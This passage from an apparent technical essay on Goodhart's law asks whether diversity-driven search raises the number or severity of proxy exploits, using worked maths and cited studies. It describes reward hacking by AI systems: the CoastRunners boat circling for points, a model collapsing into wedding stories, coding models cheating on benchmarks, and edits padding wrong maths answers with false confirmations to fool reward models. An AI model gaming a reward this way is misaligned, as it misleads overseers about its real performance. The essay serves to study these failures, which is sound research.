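Ordinary draws almost never have u above 4.9. If they were not confined to the disc, about one in 2 million would, but nearly all of those would also have a high v and fall outside the disc. Within the disc, the chance is about one in 45 trillion. For draws spread evenly over the disc, it is one in 590, so a run of 1,000 will probably include at least one such draw.

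The disc also shows that the correlation guarantees very little at this distance. For all the even draws, before any selection, the floor from Liu and colleagues is more than 100 billion standard deviations below the ordinary average. The actual average of v for these draws is 0, equal to the ordinary average.

Here, spreading out clearly leads to a much larger gap than random search does. But a convergent search doesn't draw at random. A hill-climber that starts in the middle of the disc and keeps any small step that raises u will end at u = 5 and v = 0, with a slightly larger gap than the diverse search. Garrabrant's original version doesn't involve diversity either. It keeps taking ordinary draws until one lands near the same edge.

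Diversity makes a difference in the disc only if something stops the convergent search partway. Suppose no working candidate has u between 3.5 and 4. A hill-climber taking small steps then gets stuck at 3.5, while an even search still finds candidates above 4, where the failure is worse. Diversity-driven methods are meant to overcome this kind of dead end.

### Which traits the search spreads along

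The even search also has an unusual advantage, because it varies the proxy and the goal independently. Among ordinary candidates, a high u is a good sign that v is high, but even sampling removes this correlation across all scores, so the edge of the disc is only part of the problem. At u = 3.2, for example, the even draws have values of v spread evenly between about −3.8 and 3.8, so their average gap is 3.2, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary candidates with the same score.

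Because the search can't measure the goal, the experimenter has to pick other traits for it to spread along. The result depends on how those traits relate to u and v.

Suppose the search spreads evenly along a third trait unrelated to u or v, such as the colour of a robot. It returns robots of every colour, with ordinary values of u and v. The best of 1,000 again has u of about 3.2 and v of about 2.6. The archive is as varied as before, as measured by the trait it spreads along, but the extra gap has disappeared.

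A well-chosen trait could even help. Suppose the experimenter finds a trait that closely follows the goal, so that the search spreads evenly along v while u keeps its ordinary relation to v. The best of 1,000 then has u of about 3.7 and v of about 3.0. Both values are higher than the ordinary winner's, and the gap between them is about 0.7, close to the original 0.6.

Chen and colleagues found padded maths answers, but the padding didn't make wrong answers score as right ones. These answers are a real example of spreading along a trait unrelated to the score.

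Most behaviour spaces probably fall between these cases. *Agent Spaces* (2021) treats novelty search as a family of methods, one for each way of turning agents into behaviours. It concludes that exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on the beliefs of whoever chooses the behaviours. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this choice the most challenging part of the method.

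Pressure for diversity spreads a search out when the traits are chosen reasonably. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) compared several versions of novelty search with evolution that selected on the score alone. On a task in which robots had to share a resource, score-only evolution typically explored a narrow region of behaviour space, while every version of novelty search covered the space more evenly. Giving some traits more weight focused the search on the most relevant regions.

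Convergent search can also leave the reference distribution, because the narrow region it settles in may be an unusual one. The cars that blocked the on-ramps came from training on the proxy alone, with no reward for diversity, and they still did something that human drivers hardly ever do. Adding diversity makes the search leave the distribution in many directions, including some that the score would not have favoured.

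Shihab and Afrin measured something close to this difference on a real proxy. Process reward models score each step of a piece of reasoning, and averaging those scores is one way to score the whole solution. The researchers took correct solutions to school maths problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the score. The main method was to add confident steps that falsely confirmed the wrong answer. If four steps average 0.6 and four added steps average 0.9, the overall score rises to 0.75.

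Shihab and Afrin sorted the edits into 25 cells by type and size, and gave each search 45 attempts per problem. A search for the single strongest edit found exploits in 12% of the cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 40%. But random edits reached 48%, as did going through the cells one by one, so the result is evidence for trying many kinds of edit, not for MAP-Elites in particular. The percentages also measure how widely exploits were spread across the cells, not how severe they were, and Shihab and Afrin warn against using the comparison to judge severity.

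### Selection by the proxy

A diverse search can pass through the region where a proxy is worst without harming anyone, because only selection by the proxy picks out the overrated candidates. In the disc, the average gap of an even draw is zero, because for every candidate the proxy overrates there is another that it underrates by the same amount. The individual gaps are much larger than usual, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, compared with 0.6 for ordinary draws.

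Even then, the winner isn't the candidate with the largest gap. Among 1,000 even draws, the largest gap is about 7.0, for a candidate with u near 3.5 and v near −3.5. That candidate loses to one that scores higher and has a gap of about 4.9. Severity depends on the candidate that someone uses, so it is about 4.9 even though the search reached a gap of 7.0.

Some diversity-driven methods, such as pure novelty search, do not select by the proxy. The argument applies to them only if someone afterwards picks the result with the highest proxy score, which is a natural way to use an archive and is what happens in the disc example. MAP-Elites, by contrast, selects by the proxy within each cell throughout the run.

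Searching widely can also conflict with selecting by the score. An exploit has to score well, and a search that tests many poor candidates has fewer evaluations left for finding high scores, whether or not they come from exploits. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) measured this with two populations that evolved against each other. It divided behaviour space into 625 regions and tracked which ones each method visited. Using novelty search for both populations gave the widest exploration overall, but not among high-scoring behaviours, because too much of the effort went into low-scoring regions. A variant designed to avoid those regions still explored more widely than evolution that selected by score, and it was among the methods that explored high-scoring behaviours most widely.

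The argument is therefore strongest for methods that favour high scores while spreading their search along traits connected to how the proxy fails. It is weaker for methods that do only one of these.

A designer can also weaken the last step. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it comes from a very different domain than the one where the proxy was learned. A diverse search needs a limit on how unusual the candidate is, as well as on its score. If the designer of the disc search only rejected everything with u above 3.2, the best remaining even draws would still have an average gap of about 3.2, because v is just as unpredictable there. A quantilizer limits how unusual the candidate is by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary candidates.

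## How variety among candidates changes the largest error

Variety can increase the selected candidate's error even when every candidate is ordinary and the proxy is equally accurate for all of them. Errors tend to vary more among different candidates than among near-copies, and selection favours the large errors. The extremal argument, by contrast, requires a proxy that becomes less accurate as candidates get further from the ordinary.

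### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company must choose one of three projects, all of which are worth zero. Its analysts estimate the value of each, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No individual estimate is biased, but the company picks the project with the highest estimate, which on average is 0.85 above the project's true value.

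*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced an example of regressional Goodhart in which the highest estimate is too high on average, even though the estimates as a whole are not.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. Let m be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for 3 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

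The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three projects with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring values are 1 apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54 and the company picks the best project 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the company picks the best project 98% of the time.

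### Shared errors and separate errors

Suppose a search returns 100 robots that all slide across the floor in much the same way, and the simulator has too little friction. Each robot's score includes about 3 metres that it wouldn't cover in reality. Subtracting 3 metres from every score would leave the same robot on top, so the shared error doesn't affect which robot wins. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, makes the same point about leaderboards, where a bias that raises every model's score equally can't change the winner. The winner's gap still includes the 3 metres, but they come from the simulator's low friction rather than from selection.

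If the search returns one robot that slides, one that hops and one that moves by shaking, each may depend on a different flaw in the simulator. Their errors would then differ, and the robot with the largest error would have an advantage.

A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Each of n candidates has a score made up of a goal value and an error:

M = G + E

The goal values have variance σG², and any two of them have correlation ρG. The errors have mean zero, variance σE² and pairwise correlation ρE. We assume that the goal values and errors are normally distributed, and that the errors are independent of the goal values.

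1. Split each goal value into a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own. The correlation is the shared fraction of the variance, so the candidate's own part has variance sG² = σG²(1 − ρG). In the same way, its own part of the error has variance sE² = σE²(1 − ρE).
2. Ignore the shared parts, which move every score equally. The winner is the candidate whose own parts have the largest sum, and that sum has variance sG² + sE².
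3. The expected maximum of n such sums is m × √(sG² + sE²).
4. When a sum of two independent normal variables is high, each contributes to the excess in proportion to its variance. The error's share is therefore sE²/(sG² + sE²), and the goal value has the rest.

Multiplying the last two results gives:

expected error of the winner = m × sE² / √(sG² + sE²)

expected goal gain = m × sG² / √(sG² + sE²)

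The goal gain is how much better the winner is than the average candidate. Arbuzov gives an equivalent formula for the overestimate when the candidates are uncorrelated. The table shows the formulas' results for 100 candidates whose goal values and errors each have a variance of 1.

| Correlation of goal values | Correlation of errors | Expected error | Expected goal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
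| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.26 |

Diversity can raise the winner's error, its goal gain or both, depending on what it makes more varied. When goal values and errors both become more varied, the winner's error and goal gain both triple, so the user gets a better candidate that is also more overrated. When only the errors become more varied, the error quadruples and the gain falls by more than half. When only the goal values become more varied, the gain quadruples and the error falls by more than half.

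Shihab and Afrin's edited maths solutions nearly fit the case where goal values are similar and errors vary, because all the edited answers were wrong but only some kinds of edit raised the score. An example of the opposite case is measuring how far robots jump with a tape whose zero mark is in the wrong place. The tape adds the same error to every jump, however much the robots differ, so choosing the longest measured jump works well.

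The scores alone don't show which case applies, because in both mixed cases the winner scores 2.51 above the average candidate and the scores are equally spread out. Someone has to check the goal value of at least a few candidates to find out whether they vary in goal value or in error.

Varying the candidates raises the winner's expected error more effectively than testing more of them. That error is 1.68 with 100 varied candidates. With both correlations at 0.9, a search would need about 20 trillion candidates to reach the same error.

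### What the calculation leaves out

The table shows averages over many runs, but in a single run of similar candidates, the shared error can be large in either direction. With both correlations at 0.9, the winner's total error exceeds 2 in about 7% of runs and is negative in 28%, meaning the proxy underrates the winner. With both at 0.1, the error exceeds 2 in about 34% of runs and is negative in 2%.

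More seriously, the calculation treats the shared error as random, with an average of zero. But a convergent search usually settles on one kind of candidate because that kind scored well, so the shared error is more likely to be positive.

Suppose a convergent search tries one candidate of each of 100 unrelated kinds, picks the kind that scores highest, and then tests 100 near-copies with correlations of 0.9. Choosing the kind gives the near-copies an expected shared error of about 1.60, and choosing among them adds 0.56, for a total of 2.16. Using all 200 tests on varied candidates with correlations of 0.1 would give an expected error of 1.84. The convergent search has the larger error here, but also the larger goal gain. Variety increases the error when the pools are comparable before selection, but a convergent search has already selected its pool.

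The calculation also assumes that every pair of candidates is equally similar. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality removes this assumption. It compares two pools of the same size with normally distributed scores, where each candidate has the same average score as its match in the other pool. If the expected squared difference between the scores of every pair in one pool is at least as large as for the matching pair in the other, then the first pool's expected maximum is at least as high. *Moment Inequalities for Suprema of Gaussian Random Processes* (2025) gives the version for variables with an average of zero, and *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality* covers other averages.

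For the errors alone, the theorem means that moving every pair further apart can't lower the expected largest error in the pool. In the example, the expected largest error rises from 0.79 to 2.38 when the correlation between errors falls from 0.9 to 0.1. But the candidate with the largest error doesn't always win, because its goal value counts too. The theorem can also be applied to the scores, where it gives a higher winning score but doesn't show how much of that score is error.

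Real searches may not meet its conditions. Spreading robots out by height and weight could move some pairs of errors closer together. The averages may also differ, since a diverse search tests many poor candidates. Suppose variety triples the winner's goal gain from 0.56 to 1.68 but lowers every candidate's goal value by 1.2. The winner is then 0.48 better than the average candidate of the less varied pool, so the user gets slightly less than before, and the error is still 1.68.

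### When very large errors are more common

Under a normal distribution, an error more than 6 standard deviations above the average occurs about once in a billion draws. Many real quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values far more often. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about accepting only candidates that score above a threshold and then continually raising that threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of the goal value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected goal value of the accepted candidates returns to the average for all candidates. (The proof uses a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails.) If large errors are rare enough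 and the goal value has no upper limit, the expected goal value of the accepted candidates rises without limit.

They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" and show that a common safeguard doesn't rule it out. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model while penalising it for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's response probabilities have changed.

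To see how this can fail, suppose the original model produces a response overrated by 100,000 points once in a million times. A new model produces it once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. The average score rises by about 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with about 0.19 for always choosing the better of two responses. The average goal value may hardly change, since 99.9% of the responses come from the old behaviour. If the error were light-tailed, the original model would produce such a response so rarely that making it this common would incur a large KL penalty.

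The selection method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for one class of heavy-tailed rewards. For that class, the reward it can reach grows only as a power of the logarithm of n.

All of these theorems concern selection from one fixed source of candidates, so they don't show how a varied pool differs from a uniform one. Variety affects the largest error by changing the number of independent errors in the pool. A hundred near-copies may have only one independent error, while a hundred candidates of ten unrelated kinds have about ten.

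A simple heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x^α for any x above 1. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for the median of the largest of K independent draws, which in this case is:

median of the largest = (1 − 2^(−1/K))^(−1/α)

The table compares this with standard normal errors, for α = 3.

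| Independent errors | Median largest, normal | Median largest, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 113 |

Going from 100 kinds of candidate to 10,000 makes the largest error about one and a half times as large if errors are normal, and more than four times as large if they are Pareto. The candidate with the largest error is also more likely to win in the Pareto case, because differences in goal value are small compared with that error. More varied goal values lowered the winner's error in the normal case, but they do little to lower it in the Pareto case unless they are heavy-tailed too.

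### Benign, weak and strong cases

In the cases so far, hard selection is at worst useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes this "weak" form of Goodhart's law from a "strong" form, in which harder selection makes the goal value worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the form depends on the tail of the error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal value, and used four categories for what happens as the required score rises:

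- **No Goodhart:** the goal value rises to its maximum, and the score remains informative even among the highest-scoring candidates.
- **Benign:** the goal value still rises to its maximum, but the correlation between score and goal among the accepted candidates falls to zero.
- **Weak:** the expected goal value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the expected goal value falls to its minimum.

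When goal value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal value of candidates that score above a high threshold t is roughly:

t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and no covariance (c = 0), goal value rises by about 0.67 points for each extra point of score. If c is 0.3, so that better candidates are also more overrated, it rises by about 0.62. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the case is benign whenever the goal value varies more than the error.

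That condition matters because, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, worse candidates are overrated so much more than better ones that the expected goal value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. Large errors can therefore make hard selection harmful even without a heavy tail.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case combines a heavy-tailed error with a dependence that gives the largest errors to the candidates with the lowest goal values. In one version, the average goal value is 1 and the lowest possible is 0, and candidates that score above 100 have an expected goal value of about 0.0001. A lighter tail makes the goal value fall faster here, so heaviness alone doesn't determine how bad the result is. They chose the distributions to show what can happen, and they leave open how common heavy tails are in practice.

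### When some kinds of candidate have larger errors

Errors can also differ in size from one kind of candidate to another. Arbuzov gives the example of an auction in which ten bidders estimate the value of the same item and the highest estimate wins. This favours bidders who make errors, because a bidder whose estimate is perfect wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

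Kwa and colleagues use a similar idea to show that light tails are not enough. Suppose goal values have a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within 1 of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates have no error. The proxy is unbiased at every goal value. But the highest scores come almost entirely from candidates near the average, since only they can be overrated, so the winner's expected goal value never gets much above 1. If the errors were independent of the goal value, the winner's expected goal value would rise without limit.

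Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Let right answers have scores with average μR and standard deviation σR, and wrong answers μW and σW. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n selection first improves and then gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly:

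n = exp[(μR − μW)² / (2(σW − σR)²)]

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong answers on average. If the standard deviation of scores is 0.25 larger for wrong answers, the best-scoring wrong answer is expected to overtake the best-scoring right answer at around 3,000 responses. If it is 0.5 larger, this happens at around 7. With only a few responses, the result depends mainly on the averages, so a small test can look good even when selection from many responses would fail.

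The result from Yano and colleagues is the closest of these to a claim about diversity, although they study selection from one language model rather than a search for diversity. A method that made wrong answers more varied while right answers stayed alike would move the crossover to a smaller number of responses, and one that made right answers more varied could delay or remove it.

A diverse pool may include some kinds of candidate that the proxy measures well and others that it measures badly. Picking the highest raw score then favours the badly measured kinds. A standard remedy is to shrink each score towards the average, shrinking less reliable scores more.

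Suppose all goal values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One candidate scores 3, but errors for its kind have a variance of 4, so its expected goal value is only a fifth of its score, or 0.6. Another scores 2.5, but errors for its kind have a variance of 0.25, so its expected goal value is 2.0 and it is the better choice. Comparing candidates this way requires an estimate of the error variance for each kind, and a designer is least likely to have one for unusual kinds.

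### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues also checked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the units of text that language models process, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses written by a chat model. Pythia's scores for the random sequences and Starling's for the written responses were approximately normal. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

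Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also used an optimisation method to find sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2 points more than an average response, and the chat model would almost never have written it. Using it 1% of the time would have given a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in that model, but the method searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Their measurements of the score's tail also suggest, but don't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

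In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested how the goal value changes as best-of-n selection draws on more candidates. In their theory, the goal value has an upper limit and is independent of the error. With normal errors, the goal value of the selected candidate keeps rising. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off above the average, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average.

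Their simulations were consistent with this pattern, but didn't always show all of it within the 512 candidates they tested. With the heaviest tails, the goal value rose and then fell. With one much milder heavy tail, it was still rising at 512, although the theory implies it must fall later. A good result with a given number of candidates therefore doesn't guarantee a good result with more.

Gui and colleagues then examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response, and all six were on a Python programming task. For three of these reward models, choosing from more programs made the result worse from the start, lowering the share of correct programs by 8 to 17 percentage points. One of the three was a Starling model, even though Kwa and colleagues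 had found an approximately normal spread of scores on general text for a Starling model of the same size.

These experiments also test selection rather than diversity, since the responses came from ordinary sampling, with no reward for variety. They show that a reward model's reliability on the responses it scores highest can depend heavily on the task.

Gui and colleagues also tried limiting the number of candidates as a remedy. They used half of the prompts to decide whether to set a limit, and tested that decision on the other half. In the six bad combinations, this raised the share of correct programs by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from all 32 candidates.

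## The counter-view: different exploits, but no more and no worse

According to the counter-view, exploits arise because the search selects by the proxy, and any search that keeps high scorers favors candidates the proxy overrates. Rewarding diversity only spreads that pressure over more kinds of candidates, so exploits become more varied but no more common or severe.

This view is mostly implicit in work on why exploits occur. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) traces reward hacking, the usual name for exploitation in trained systems, to a score that specifies the goal incompletely or incorrectly. On that account, the fault exists before any search begins. Dharna and colleagues likewise blame single-minded optimisation of an objective, and their 26 cases come from many branches of machine learning. Neither work concludes that diversity is harmless. Lehman asks whether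 searches that diverge creatively have different safety problems from those that optimise an explicit objective, but leaves the question open.

Lehman also says that researchers usually deal with an exploit by patching the score and running the search again. The new score may have a different exploit that needs its own patch. After eight rounds, a convergent search could have found the same eight exploits that a diverse search returns in one run. The diverse search would have found them sooner, but the proxy would have had the same flaws.

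### Severe exploits without a reward for variety

Searches that select only on the proxy already find very bad exploits. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. An agent that OpenAI trained on the points found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add that it lost every race.

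Suppose a typical human result counts as 100 on both the proxy and the goal. The agent then scores 120 on the proxy and close to 0 on the goal, so the gap is about 120. A diverse search could make the gap much larger only by finding a way to earn even more points, because the goal value can hardly fall further.

A language model provides an even more uniform case. *Mysteries of mode collapse* retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, whose team at OpenAI accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's text ended up describing a wedding party. The story usually led there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The account is second-hand, and the team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. If it is accurate, nearly every output was an exploit of the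 same kind.

Newer studies have measured how training on a reward affects cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained language models on a task where they could cheat, then tested them on separate programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate was 0.03 after fine-tuning on example solutions and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate rose from 0.04 before either stage to 0.41 after both. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models on identical tasks and found much more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3.

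These results show that severe exploitation doesn't require a reward for variety. But none of them includes a diverse search on the same proxy, so they can't rule out that such a reward would add something. Anecdotes are also a biased sample, because they leave out convergent searches that stall before reaching an exploit. Diversity might help those searches reach one.

### How much room one exploit takes

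In the wedding case, one exploit ended up in everything the model wrote. An archive can prevent that. If an exploit fits only one of 1,000 filled cells in MAP-Elites, it is the parent of about one in 1,000 new candidates. In an ordinary evolutionary search that breeds from the highest-scoring candidates, its descendants could soon fill the population.

This protects the rest of the archive, but it may not help the user. Someone who picks the highest-scoring elite will still pick the exploit if it has the top score, even if it occupies only one cell. Some flaws can also be exploited in many cells. If a simulated floor has too little friction, tall, short, heavy and light robots can all slide across it.

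An archive also keeps many families of solutions alive, and each may have an exploit of its own. Suppose each family hides one with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and the search explores every family thoroughly. The discovery chance for n families is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of discovering at least one exploit is 4.9% with 5 families and 39.5% with 50. The expected share of families with an exploit is 1% in both cases. The counter-view is right about exploit share in this example, but the discovery chance is eight times as high with 50 families. If exploits outscore honest solutions, a user who takes the top candidate gets an exploit in 39.5% of runs instead of 4.9%.

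The number of families also has a small effect on severity. About 9% of runs with 50 families contain at least two exploits, compared with only about 0.1% of runs with 5 families. When a run contains more than one exploit, selection can favour the more overrated one.

The result depends on the families having separate flaws. If they all run in the same simulator and share its one flaw, either every family has the exploit or none does. The chance of finding it is then 1%, no matter how many families the search tries.

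### Breadth at the expense of depth

A search with a fixed budget can't explore 50 families as thoroughly as 5, which may keep it from finding the exploits that take the most work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that the four kinds of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, starting with regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial.

*SpecBench* (2026) reports a pattern like this in coding agents, where the gap between proxy and real performance widened as the agents got more steps. It also found that models that cheat more often don't always cheat more severely. On a benchmark for writing fast GPU code, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate of three models (70.5%) but the largest average gaps, while Claude-Opus-4.5 had the highest rate (84.0%) and smaller gaps.

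The earlier calculation changes when the budget is limited. Suppose a search divides 1,000 evaluations equally among its families, and each evaluation in a family with a hidden exploit has a fixed chance of finding it.

| Chance of finding a hidden exploit, per evaluation | Discovery chance, 5 families | Discovery chance, 50 families |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 8.7% |
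| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Breadth increases the chance of finding an exploit most when exploits are easy to find. When they are very hard to find, only the total number of evaluations matters. Some exploits need a long series of improvements, such as learning to time the circle in the lagoon, and a search that gives each family 20 evaluations might never complete the series.

But where following the score leads to a dead end, a varied search may reach higher scores with the same budget. A larger budget also weakens the argument that variety slows progress, since the search can then explore many families well. *Embedded Agency* itself warns that a sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some candidates that work against the searcher's aims.

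### Picking at random from the best candidates

Some people might go further and claim that variety protects against exploits. If the user picks at random from many good candidates, an exploit with the top score has no special advantage. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented at a 2016 workshop, turns this idea into a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, outlines the method:

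1. Choose a base distribution, for example the actions that a person would be likely to take.
2. Rank its candidates by the proxy.
3. Keep the top fraction, q.
4. Pick one of these at random, giving each the same relative chance as in the base distribution.

No candidate can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if harmful candidates make up a share p of that distribution:

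chance of harm ≤ p / q

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates and q is 0.1, so the quantilizer picks at random from the top 100. If p is 0.001, only one candidate is harmful. Even if that candidate has the highest score, the quantilizer picks it only 1% of the time, whereas choosing the highest-scoring candidate would pick it every time. If p is 0.05, 50 candidates are harmful. In the worst case, all 50 are in the top 100, and the chance of harm is 50%.

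By the same reasoning, picking from the top tenth does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as picking from the base distribution, and picking from the top hundredth does at most 100 times as much. The factor multiplies with each choice, so three choices from the top tenth can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This helps explain why MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

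The protection therefore depends on a base distribution in which harm is known to be rare, and an archive that covers behaviour space evenly isn't such a distribution. Suppose a strange gait turns up once in a million ordinary draws but fills one of an archive's 1,000 cells. A random pick from the archive is then 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary draw to be that gait. If the gait also scores in the archive's top tenth, a random pick from that tenth is 10,000 times as likely.

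The p/q bound still holds if the archive is the base distribution, but p is then the share of elites that are harmful, and possibly nobody has checked that share. It could be much higher than the share among ordinary candidates, because each elite has already beaten its rivals in the same cell on the proxy. The essay *when to use quantilization* points out that there is no guarantee for a method that picks something the base distribution never contains, and an archive may hold many such candidates.

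The essay also describes cases where another method does better than quantilizing, which suits a proxy whose hidden errors can make a candidate much worse than it looks, but not much better. If the possible hidden loss has a known limit, taking the highest score can be reasonable. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution gives a guarantee.

### Where the reward comes from

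Everitt and colleagues studied random choice in reinforcement learning. In their model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The two differ in "corrupt" states, such as the boat's lagoon. If corruption can take any form, every agent does badly in the worst case, because it can't distinguish true high rewards from corrupt ones.

Random choice helps if corrupt states are rare and good ones are plentiful. The agent visits every state, picks at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the threshold is about 0.968. If good states are as plentiful as the analysis assumes, at least 3.2% of all states qualify. At most 0.1 of those 3.2 percentage points are corrupt, so the agent picks an uncorrupted state at least 96.8% of the time. Its average true reward is therefore at least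 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. That is at most about 0.06 less than a perfect agent would get, while an agent that maximises the observed reward can end up with almost no true reward.

This works because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximising agent prefers. Everitt and colleagues note that if corrupt states were distributed at random, choosing at random would not help.

Random behaviour alone isn't enough either. Suppose one action leads to a state with a real reward of 0.99, and 99 other actions lead to a corrupt state that appears to give a reward of 1 but has a real reward of 0. An agent that picks a random action ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks randomly between the two states ends up there half the time. The same problem occurs with whole strategies, since many different routes may all get their reward from one corrupt state, and choosing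 among them gives no protection.

An archive can have this problem too, because its cells record traits such as height or foot contact, not which part of the simulator produces the score.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile, which appeared to be worth 1 but was actually worth 0. They compared the random-choice agent with two versions of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action from experience. The standard version usually took the action that looked best, but occasionally took a random one. The softmax version chose more randomly but favoured actions that looked better. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, with the random-choice agent's threshold set to 0.8.

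| Goal tiles | Standard Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Random choice above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The random-choice agent did well only when there were several good tiles, and its results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile, lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised its average to 0.38.

In the boat race, the lagoon strategy scored only about 20% more than a winning one. The researchers also speculate that an agent might therefore need to give up only about 20% of the score to choose from a large range of winning strategies.

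### Several possible rewards

Variety can also be a hedge when the designer isn't sure which reward is right. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) train a model on several possible rewards at once. The model produces a set of answers, and under each possible reward only the best answer in the set counts.

Suppose either reward A or reward B is right, with equal probability, and each gives 1 point to a different answer. The model gives two answers and is scored on the better one. If it always gives A's answer, it scores 1 under A and 0 under B, for an average of 0.5. If it instead chooses between A's and B's answers at random each time, with equal probability, each appears in the pair 75% of the time, so the average is 0.75. Training therefore favours a mixture, and the variety in the model's answers reflects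 the designer's uncertainty about the reward.

In one experiment, a small language model learned to solve maths problems from a panel of eight judges, of which six, three or one were correct. With bad judges, the new method performed better than standard training and cautious methods such as using the lowest score on the panel. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, so it is evidence only for the method as a whole. One test also counted a problem as solved if any of several answers was right, which favours varied answers.

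GX-Chen and colleagues criticize simpler ways to encourage variety. If training rewards randomness directly, the best policy keeps some probability on every action, including very bad ones. A diversity bonus can also rank a varied policy with low reward above a less varied policy with higher reward. Variety can therefore lower the goal value even when the proxy is accurate.

### What training studies show about variety and hacking

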